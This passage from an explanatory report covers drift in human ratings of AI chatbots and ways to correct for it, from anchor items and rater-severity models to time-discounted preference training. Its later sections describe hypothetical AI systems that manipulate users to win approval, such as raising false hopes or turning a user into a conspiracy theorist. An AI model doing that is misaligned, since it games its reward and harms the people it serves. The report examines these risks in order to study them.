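| How did this freelancer compare to your expectations? | Much worse, worse, about the same, better, far better, beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |
| How does this freelancer compare to others you have hired? | Worst I've hired, below average, average, above average, well above average, best I've hired | 3.76 |

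Employers chose the top score 80.6 per cent of the time on the numeric scale, but no more than 35.8 per cent on any scale with words. If ratings were independent, two freelancers would both get the top score 65 per cent of the time with numbers and at most 13 per cent with words.

The wider spread was informative. Employers were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire freelancers they had called the best they'd hired, compared with 1.18 times for freelancers who got a 5. Garg and Johari suggest that people don't feel dishonest giving a mediocre worker a 5, because 5 has come to mean "acceptable", but would feel dishonest calling that worker the best they had ever hired. Some leniency remained, since employers using the last scale rated more than 80 per cent of freelancers above average.

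The trial's results on drift are less clear. Average ratings on the new scales didn't visibly rise in 90 days, whereas the average on a numeric scale that the site introduced in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in its first three months. But among employers who gave at least ten ratings, scores gradually rose, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. A software error also made the researchers exclude some of the busiest employers. The rise among frequent raters matters for AI because a paid annotator may give 100 ratings within days.

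Comparative wording can also cause other kinds of drift. An answer that is "better than I expected" this year may be only "about what I expected" next year, because people's expectations can change. Similarly, if people rate a chatbot against others, its rating can fall when a competitor improves. Wording that describes the answer itself, such as "I could use this without changing it", would probably be more stable.

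New wording has drawbacks too. The new ratings can't be compared directly with older ones unless the developer runs both scales for a while, and the wording takes more effort to read. When the site shuffled the options on the last scale, the average fell from 3.76 to 3.46, partly because some employers tended to pick whichever option came first.

### Keeping ratings private

Privacy removes some reasons for rating inflation, such as fear of retaliation, but it doesn't undo people's existing habits. All the questions in Garg and Johari's trial were private, yet employers still gave a 5 on the numeric scale 80% of the time.

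For one group, the trial also added a note to the question about other freelancers, saying that the answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score. The note was informative because the site did use other private ratings in its public scores. Yet the average rating was 3.78 with the note and 3.76 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Employers may have ignored the note, doubted it, or rated out of habit.

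Private scores on the same site had risen after employers learned that the scores would become public, so privacy may be better at preventing inflation than at reversing it. If so, a developer would do best to make ratings private from the start.

Most ratings of AI are already private, so their consequences for the rater matter more than who can see them. A vendor could stop paying annotators for agreeing with their colleagues on matters of taste, which would remove one reason to follow a shifting norm. It would still need to catch careless work, for example by including a few answers with plain factual errors. These changes would not prevent hedonic adaptation, because people get used to a chatbot whether or not anyone sees their ratings.

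### Mixing in anchor items

An anchor item is a fixed answer that people rate again at intervals. If its average rating rises from 4.1 to 4.4, the raters or the rating process must have changed, since the answer is the same. Anchor items work best if they are mixed randomly among new answers and raters don't know which answers are anchors.

Speech researchers usually ask listeners to rate computer-generated voices from 1 to 5 and report the average, but comparing averages from different tests can mislead. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate systems from a 2013 competition again, alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. If an old system scored 4 in 2013 and a new one scored 4 in the later test, they would look equally good, even though listeners in the later test would have given the old one about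 3.

Listeners heard the old voices next to better ones, so the drop doesn't prove that their standards had risen over the years. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) tested the effect of this context. It started with ratings of 187 systems, including some recordings of human speech, and had new listeners rate smaller groups of the best ones. When listeners heard only the top 11, the lowest-ranked of these scored 1.28 points less than it had among all 187, while the scores of the highest-ranked changed much less. If the new listeners had been stricter overall, the best systems' scores should have dropped too, so the listeners were more likely spreading their scores over the whole scale.

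Even in tests designed around anchors, ratings can depend on the other samples. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports that Le Maguer's team recommends alternatives such as MUSHRA, in which listeners compare several samples, including a reference recording and one or more fixed anchors. But Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores depended on whether the other samples were mostly good or bad, even though the anchors stayed the same.

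Ratings can be stable when the whole test stays the same. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) repeated Google's listening tests within about a year, using the same questions and recordings. The average score changed by only 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021. A developer could therefore give raters a separate batch each month made up entirely of anchors. This would keep the context constant, but it wouldn't show how the context of an ordinary batch affects the new answers. Including anchors in both kinds of batch would help separate a change in the raters from a change in the answers around the anchors.

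The main cost is paying annotators to rate answers the developer already has. If each judgement costs $1 to $10, as Lambert estimates for preference data, 1,000 anchor ratings a month would cost $12,000 to $120,000 a year. Annotators may also start to recognise the anchors, so the developer needs a large pool of them and should replace only a few at a time. The anchors should cover good and bad answers in several styles, because people may, for example, get used to warmth without becoming stricter about accuracy.

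### What Arena's fixed model cannot show

Arena, the public voting site, uses a model as an anchor. Its scores come from pairwise comparisons, so only the differences between them are meaningful. To keep the scores comparable over time, the site fixed the score of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, at 1114. Each time it recalculated the scores, it set the other models' scores relative to Mixtral's.

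This makes the scores easier to read, but it can't show whether voters have become harder to please. The table gives three hypothetical changes from the same starting scores.

| | Mixtral-8x7B | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 1114 | 1214 | 1314 |
| Every model becomes 50 points less appealing | 1114 | 1214 | 1314 |
| Only Mixtral becomes 50 points less appealing | 1114 | 1264 | 1364 |
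| Models B and C both improve by 50 points | 1114 | 1264 | 1364 |

A loss of appeal that affects every model equally doesn't show up in Arena's pairwise votes. If voters tire only of Mixtral's style, the other models seem to have improved. A second unchanged model would reveal this, but not a change that affected both unchanged models equally. To detect that kind of change, Arena needs an absolute judgement, such as the share of "both bad" votes.

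An unchanged model's results also vary with what people ask. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. These chats had longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the chat came from the same company's model. Arena corrected for both biases. It counted only the votes from these chats that picked a winner, so including them in the total would lower the share of "both bad" votes even if nobody had become more satisfied.

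Retiring a model causes another problem, because people can no longer vote on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues more broadly that retiring models makes Arena's rankings less reliable. If the anchor were retired, its position would depend on the tastes of past voters. Saved answers avoid this problem and keep the prompts fixed, though some of them go out of date, as a good 2024 answer about the best phone to buy would by 2026.

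### Asking the same people again

Anchor ratings can change because different people are giving them. Asking the same people to rate the same answers again rules out this cause.

Health researchers do something similar with the "then-test", which Prati and Senik trace to 1979 work by Howard and colleagues. Suppose a patient rates their quality of life at 60 out of 100 before an operation and 65 a few months after it. The researcher then asks the patient to re-rate their quality of life before the operation, and the patient now says 45. If the patient remembers that period accurately, their grading has become 15 points stricter, and the real improvement is 20 points instead of 5.

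Prati and Senik's correction for national happiness also relies on such memories, but a developer can save the original answer and have the user rate it again. Suppose a user rates an answer 80 in January and 70 in June, when they rate a new model's answer 82. The new answer is only 2 points above the old one's January rating, but it is 12 points better by the user's current standards. The 12-point difference holds whether the user has adapted or become a stricter grader, though the developer can't tell from the ratings which happened.

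People also react differently to an answer the second time they read it. A joke is less funny, and advice is less useful once the problem is solved. Developers could check for this by also showing some of January's answers to people who have never seen them.

People are inconsistent even when their preferences haven't drifted, so a few repeated ratings are weak evidence of drift. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Noise alone would produce this result if people had an 80 per cent chance of choosing their usual favourite each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Drift would make people tend to switch in one direction, for example from warm answers to plain ones.

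*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used hidden repeats to check for drift. Two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6 per cent of examples from 2026 in the first batch and 10 per cent in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Among that annotator's 80 repeats, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way. This is consistent with growing annoyance, but two changes could easily be chance. The examples appeared in random order, so drift would have affected every group of papers about equally. Developers can protect comparisons between models in the same way, by shuffling the models' answers together.

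Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used human feedback datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output more than once. They acknowledge that repeating every rating would be expensive but argue that even a small set of repeats can be useful. How small it can be is an open question. They also warn that repeats can't show whether people understand the question as intended. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent.

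### Scoring a fixed story

Saved answers don't work well for questions about a whole product, such as "How satisfied are you with this assistant?" For these questions, survey researchers can use an anchoring vignette, a short description of a fixed case. Each person rates the vignette on the same scale as their own case.

One vignette might describe an assistant that usually gets facts right but needs several reminders about what the user wants. Another might describe one that often invents facts. Suppose a user gives these scores:

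| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that often invents facts | 20 | 20 |
| Assistant that is usually right but needs reminders | 80 | 65 |
| The user's own assistant | 70 | 65 |

On January's scale, the user's satisfaction with their own assistant has risen from 70 to 80, even though its rating fell. In June the user rates it level with the better vignette, which they rated 80 in January. The two vignettes also show that the user has compressed the scale rather than lowered every score by the same amount.

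This correction assumes that users judge the vignettes and their own assistant by the same standard, and that the experiences described would satisfy them as much as before. Hedonic adaptation could make the second assumption false. Someone used to excellent assistants may find the idea of repeated reminders more frustrating, so a lower score for that vignette would partly reflect a real change in satisfaction. Vignettes are therefore better at correcting for rescaling than at detecting adaptation. They are easy to add to a survey, but they make it longer, and people have to imagine an experience instead of having it.

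### Waiting for the outcome

People often rate an answer before they know whether it was any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on later judgements would produce better advice. They built a chatbot to help people choose products in an online shop. It could see each product's price and features, but customers had to ask about them.

The researchers used another AI model to simulate customers. For one version of the chatbot, the simulated customers judged the service immediately after the conversation. For the other, they judged it only after making their decision and learning how it had turned out, for example whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. Raising false hopes can win a chatbot immediate approval, but it should help less if the customer sees the result before judging. Liang and colleagues call the method hindsight simulation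 because the outcome is simulated too.

They then tested both versions on 200 people, who shopped for products that had to meet set requirements. The participants rated the chatbot, found out whether any product they had bought met the requirements, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
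|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A purchase that didn't meet the requirements scored −1 for usefulness, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and might have chosen the worse one.

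This is good evidence for collecting ratings later when an answer has a clear outcome, but it is not evidence about drift, because the participants lowered their ratings after learning something new. The test was also simple. Participants chose from a few set questions, the chatbot gave prewritten replies, and the purchases were not real. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a short simulation may miss the consequences of longer, more complicated decisions.

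Correcting for adaptation requires ratings after repeated use. Warm chatbots lost much of their lead during the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, so ratings from the last week would have better shown the amount of warmth that experienced users enjoy. A simulated outcome wouldn't show this unless the simulation included users getting used to the chatbot.

Waiting to ask for ratings delays feedback and makes it harder to use. If someone has 20 conversations in a month with ten answers each, a single rating at the end covers 200 answers and doesn't show which were good. A developer could instead ask experienced users to compare individual answers, which gives more precise feedback without relying on first impressions. People who dislike the product may leave before they become experienced users, so the developer should also try to reach those who stopped using it.

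### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot improved between January and June. In both months, raters use a 1-to-5 scale to score the chatbot's latest answers mixed with the same batch of anchor answers.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor answers | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| New answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | +0.4 |

The anchor answers haven't changed, so the developer treats their rise of 0.3 as drift and subtracts it:

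(4.6 − 4.2) − (4.4 − 4.1) = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

The correction removes three quarters of the apparent improvement. It assumes that drift raised the new answers' ratings by 0.3, as it did the anchors'. The speech tests show that this assumption can fail. Suppose raters became 0.4 more generous towards everything, but the anchors lost 0.1 because they now looked worse beside the new answers. The real gain would then be zero. The correction could also remove too much. If many of the new answers already had perfect scores in January, greater generosity might have raised their average by only 0.2, and the real gain would be 0.2.

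The result may also be too small to distinguish from chance. When Camp and colleagues repeated tests with about 1,000 ratings each, the two averages typically differed by 0.068 points, which implies a standard error of about 0.06 for each average. The audit combines four averages. If their errors were independent and of that size, the standard error of the corrected gain would be

√(4 × 0.06²) = 0.12

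The 95 per cent range would run from about −0.14 to 0.34, so the chatbot might not have improved. Having the same people rate both sets of answers should narrow the range, because some of each person's generosity or strictness would cancel out.

The developer can test the main assumption by asking June's raters to score some of the answers that were new in January. If those answers now average 4.5, their ratings have drifted by 0.3, the same as the anchors' ratings. If they average 4.6, June's new answers are no better than January's, and the apparent gain of 0.1 arose because the anchors' ratings drifted less than those of the other answers.

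## Adjusting for drift after the ratings are in

The audit corrects a single average, but to train a reward model, a developer has to correct thousands of individual ratings from different people and dates, often without any anchor items. Researchers have handled similar problems in film ratings and school exams with statistical models that allow each rater's standards to change over time. A developer can also give older ratings less weight, or compare ratings with what users write.

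### Film ratings that depend on the date

In early 2004, the average rating on Netflix, which then rented out films, jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million dated ratings from the site. Koren's model predicts the rating that user u would give film i at time t:

rating = μ + b_u(t) + b_i(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

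Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u(t) is how generous the user is at that time, and b_i(t) is how much people in general like the film. The last term measures how well the film's features, q_i, fit the user's current tastes, p_u(t).

In Koren's example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above the average film, and Joe, a critical user, rates films 0.3 stars lower than most people. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic*, leaving out his particular tastes, is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9. If Joe later became another 0.4 stars stricter, the prediction would fall to 3.5, but the 0.5 stars added for *Titanic* wouldn't change.

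The user's generosity consists of a constant, a gradual trend and a separate adjustment for each day the user rated something. The film's score changes only about every ten weeks. Koren added these parts step by step, without the term for tastes, and measured the typical error in predicting later ratings.

| Model | Typical error in stars |
|---|---|
| Constant scores for users and films | 0.9799 |
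| Films' scores can change | 0.9771 |
| Users' generosity can also change gradually | 0.9731 |
| Users' generosity can also change for a single day | 0.9605 |
| Users can also stretch or compress the scale | 0.9555 |

About half of the improvement came from the single-day adjustments and only a sixth from gradual changes in generosity, though these shares depend partly on the order of the steps. A user's ratings on any one day tended to cluster around the same value, perhaps because of the user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. Much of what looks like drift in one person's ratings may therefore be day-to-day variation.

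A user's future mood is unknown, so the model sets the single-day adjustment to zero when it predicts future ratings. A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* says these adjustments are useful because they clean the old data. If someone gave every film high marks one Tuesday, the model attributes the high marks to the day instead of the films.

In the full model, which includes tastes, allowing for time reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. Even small reductions were hard to achieve. Netflix had offered a prize for cutting its own system's error of 0.9514 by 10 per cent, and it took almost three years for a team to win it.

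### What caused the jump

Koren also used the model to investigate the 2004 jump in ratings. Ratings from people who had joined earlier rose too, so an influx of new users with less refined tastes does not fully explain the jump. Koren then split the predictions into a part that reflects users' tastes and a part that reflects general scores for users and films. The taste part rose steadily from early 2004, which suggests that Netflix was getting better at matching people with films. The general part jumped once and then levelled off, which suggests that people had started using the scale differently.

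Koren did not find out what caused that change. One suggestion was that Netflix had changed the labels on its stars, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it". Netflix may instead have started steering everyone towards films that almost everybody likes, which would have raised the general scores of the films people rated without anyone grading more generously.

### Using the same idea in a reward model

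A developer could add a similar term to a reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r(x) + b_u(t))

The reward model would learn the quality of the answer, r(x), and the user's generosity, b_u(t), together. The developer would then use only r(x) to train the language model. If users became more generous in December, b_u(t) could account for their higher ratings, so the reward model wouldn't need to attribute them to longer answers or more compliments.

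Adjusting for drift after the ratings are collected works only if the same items are rated at different times, as at Netflix, where users kept rating old films. If users rate only version 1 of a chatbot in January and only version 2 in December, the developer can't tell whether a rise in ratings came from better answers or more generous users. The developer would also need some December ratings of version 1's answers.

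Even with overlapping data, the model can't separate hedonic adaptation from stricter grading, because both lower b_u(t).

When people compare two answers, b_u(t) cancels out, but changes in taste do not. The developer could allow for those changes by letting the value of a feature such as warmth vary with t. For adaptation, t should probably be the number of conversations a person has had with the chatbot instead of the date, because by December someone who joined in January has had more time to get used to the chatbot than someone who has just joined.

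### Examiners who become stricter

Exam boards face a similar problem, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on who graded the essay or on which day. Many use a statistical model that estimates students' ability and examiners' severity together. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes versions in which severity can change. For a single essay question, the basic formula amounts to

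ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = 1.7 × (θ − β_rt − d_k)

where P_k is the chance of getting score k, θ is the student's ability, β_rt is the severity of examiner r at time t, and d_k is how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose a student's ability is 0.5, the examiner's severity is 0, and d_4 is 0. The right-hand side is 0.5, so the student is about 1.6 times (e^0.5) as likely to get a 4 as a 3. If the examiner's severity rises to 0.5, the two scores become equally likely, although the essay is the same.

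Earlier models estimated severity separately for each period, which is unreliable when an examiner has graded only a few essays. Uto instead assumes that severity in one period is usually close to severity in the period before:

β_rt = β_r,t−1 + random change

The typical size of the random change differs between examiners, so the model also estimates how unstable each one is.

To test this, Uto had ten people grade 134 essays over four days. Three others were told to change their severity in set ways, such as becoming stricter every day, and the model recovered those patterns. In simulations, linking each period to the previous one helped most when only two or three examiners graded each student. That is encouraging for AI feedback, where often only one person rates an answer. But annotators' standards can also change suddenly, and a model built for gradual change may take several periods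 to adjust.

Raters change in other ways besides severity. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) describes effects of practice and fatigue, and examiners who move towards the middle or the extremes of the scale. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) looks for changes in accuracy and in the use of score categories among examiners of an American English literature exam. Subtracting a tired examiner's average severity doesn't make their marks more accurate.

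Drift in exam grading may be quite small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the testing company Measurement Inc. of research on one programme, reports that drift changed students' final scores by less than one point in total, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Maths grading was fairly stable, while essay grading became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. This is probably weak evidence about chatbot users, who have no grading instructions and nobody checking their scores.

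### Giving old comparisons less weight

Instead of modelling how raters change, a developer can make older data count for less. Son and colleagues developed a version of DPO that does this, called non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO). Ordinary DPO gives every comparison the same weight. NS-DPO multiplies the penalty for each comparison by a weight that depends on its age:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) × ln P(winner preferred to loser)

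T is the present, t is the time of the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows the weights when γ is 0.9.

| Time of comparison | Weight |
|---|---|
| Latest step (t = T − 1) | 1 |
| 5 steps earlier | 0.59 |
| 10 steps earlier | 0.35 |
| 20 steps earlier | 0.12 |
| 50 steps earlier | 0.005 |

If the data covers 100 steps with the same number of comparisons in each, the weights add up to only 10 full steps. The weighting makes the average noisier, so a weighted average of all 100 steps would be about as noisy as an ordinary average of 19.

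The right value of γ depends on how long a step is. In the earlier example, where support for the warmer answer fell from 80 to 50 per cent over four rounds of training, weighting the rounds equally gave an average of 65 per cent. With one step per round, a γ of 0.9 lowers the average only to 64 per cent. A γ of 0.5 lowers it to 57 per cent, but gives the oldest round only an eighth of the weight of the newest.

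Son and colleagues derive a value for γ from a simplified version of the problem:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

B is the total amount preferences can move, and d is the number of features they depend on. With 8 features, 100 steps and a B of 8, the discount factor γ would be 0.9. The formula makes sense, since faster drift calls for a steeper discount, but to use it the developer has to know in advance how much drift to expect.

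They also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. For a given amount of drift, halving this limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times as much in standard results for stable preferences.

### Tests with manufactured drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on data with drift they had created themselves. In one test, they spread the prompts and answers from UltraFeedback over 100 time steps. One reward model chose the winning answers until a switch at step 51, 66 or 81, and a different one chose them after that. They also varied how often the two reward models disagreed, from 50 to 100 per cent of comparisons. They then trained a small Llama 2 model and checked whether it agreed with the second reward model on new prompts.

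A late switch is hard for ordinary DPO because, if it happens at step 81, 80 per cent of the training data reflects the old preferences. With a γ of 0.95, as in this test, the last 20 steps have about 65 per cent of the total weight, so the new preferences outweigh the old ones.

In a second test, the labels changed from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones. In a third, the researchers gradually blended Americans' answers to survey questions into those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil.

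| Drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Sudden switch between reward models or labels | NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary methods when the switch was late and affected most comparisons |
| Gradual change from helpfulness to safety | NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate |
| Gradual change from American to foreign survey answers | NS-DPO was more than 60 per cent accurate, ordinary methods about 55 per cent |
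| No drift | NS-DPO and ordinary DPO were about equally accurate |

The last result suggests that a mild discount does little harm when preferences are stable, at least with 10,000 comparisons and a γ of 0.95. The researchers also added the time step to each prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn from it, but this hardly helped. A developer therefore probably can't solve the problem just by including dates in the training data.

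These tests show that NS-DPO can cope with drift of a known kind, but they are not evidence that human raters drift this way. Only the survey test used people's opinions, and the researchers created the change in it by blending opinions from two countries. In the test with helpfulness and safety labels, they chose γ using the date of the switch, which a real developer wouldn't know.

Evidence from real ratings is less favourable to discounting old ones. Koren tried giving older Netflix ratings less weight and found that predictions improved as the discount became milder and were best with no discount, even though users' tastes and standards had changed. Much of what people liked years ago was still informative, and old ratings helped show which films appeal to the same people. For example, two films that many users loved in the same week of 2001 probably still have something in common.

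This result may not carry over fully to AI. Koren was predicting individual users' ratings and had an average of about 200 per person, so discarding any hurt the predictions. A reward model usually combines many people's judgements, so losing some does less harm. Still, Koren's result is a good reason to check a discount against recent human ratings before using it.

Few later methods seem to address drift over months. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also adds a time-based discount to preference training, but it deals with changes within a conversation, such as when a user asks for a vegetarian recipe and later decides to include chicken.

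### Comparing ratings with follow-up messages

Filippas and colleagues used employers' comments on the freelancing site as a second measure of satisfaction. A developer could do the same with the messages users send after an answer. Someone who replies "that fixed it" is probably satisfied, while someone who asks the same question again probably isn't.

The developer would train a model on January's messages to predict whether the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, apply it to June's messages, and calculate:

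drift = change in actual ratings − change in predicted ratings

Suppose the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 70 to 78 per cent, while the share predicted from the messages rises from 70 to 73 per cent. Three points of the rise would reflect greater satisfaction, and the other five would be rating inflation. If the actual and predicted shares both fell, lower satisfaction would be the likelier cause, whether from worse answers or from adaptation. In principle, this method can separate adaptation from stricter grading, which ratings alone can't do.

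This adjustment assumes that people keep expressing satisfaction in the same way, which is doubtful for chatbots. Users might stop writing "thanks" once a chatbot becomes familiar, even if they are just as pleased. The model would then underestimate June's satisfaction and overestimate rating inflation. Whether users repeat a question depends less on manners, but they also repeat hard questions more often, so the developer would have to compare similar questions.

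Many ratings also have no follow-up message. Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, as Meta found with its social chatbots. Users may leave because their problem is solved or because they have given up. The method would work best where users write a comment with their rating, as employers did on the freelancing site. No one seems to have published such an analysis of drift in AI ratings.

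### When newer ratings are worse

All discounting assumes that newer ratings are a better guide than older ones. Whether that is true depends on why the ratings changed.

| Reason for the change | Effect of favouring recent data |
|---|---|
| Experience has changed people's tastes | The model learns their current tastes |
| People have become more generous with stars | The model relies on the most inflated ratings |
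| People have become more generous, but the data consists of direct comparisons | The model gains nothing and loses useful data |
| Annotators have become tired or careless | The model relies on the noisiest judgements |
| The chatbot has taught people to enjoy flattery | The model learns a taste that the chatbot created |
| Many new users have joined | The model learns more from first impressions |

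On the freelancing site, where ratings inflated over time, someone who discounted the older ratings would lose the ones that best distinguished good work from excellent work.

A discount also treats a change caused by fatigue the same as a considered change of mind, which Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow. A developer should therefore look for the cause first, for example with anchor items, and keep the old ratings and their dates in case the diagnosis is wrong.

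### Whose preferences should count

If people have only become stricter graders, they are as satisfied as before and the developer just has to correct the scores. If their preferences have changed, someone must decide which ones the AI should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

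The best argument for following Alice's initial preferences is that she formed them before the assistant could influence her, and when she wasn't hungry. If the assistant is judged only by those preferences, it has less to gain from wearing down her resolve. But people can start out with preferences they would be better off losing. A therapy chatbot that served a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question. Retraining it on new ratings might not help, because by then the user might ask for more of that encouragement.

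The best argument for using a person's current preferences is that she has to live with the result. Adults can usually change their minds without permission from their earlier selves. But an AI system can gain by changing what people want. For example, a system could show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first scores −100 by his original standards but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. After three, the total is +100. A system that adds up Bob's approval at each moment would therefore convert him if it had more than two chances to show him something.

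One reason to rely on later preferences is that people often judge a decision better once they know how it turned out, as shoppers did in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. But this standard gives the system even more freedom to influence people, since it ignores what they thought along the way. Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat fast food every day. She would then be truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her earlier.

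NS-DPO still involves this choice. Son and colleagues explain that it prioritizes the preferences people have at the time of training. After the model is released, those gradually become past preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They invented their examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples don't measure how often it would. One of the cautious standards allows the AI to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, that means showing him nothing. The standard would also rule out much useful help, since any one version of the person could block it by objecting.

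The standard is less restrictive when people's preferences partly agree. In the earlier example, a new user liked a warmth of 5 best and an experienced user liked 2 best. Suppose the alternative is a chatbot with no warmth. The standard rules out anything above 4, because the experienced user would prefer no warmth at all, and anything below 2, because both users would prefer 2. Between 2 and 4, more warmth pleases the new user and displeases the experienced one, so the developer still has to decide how much each should count.
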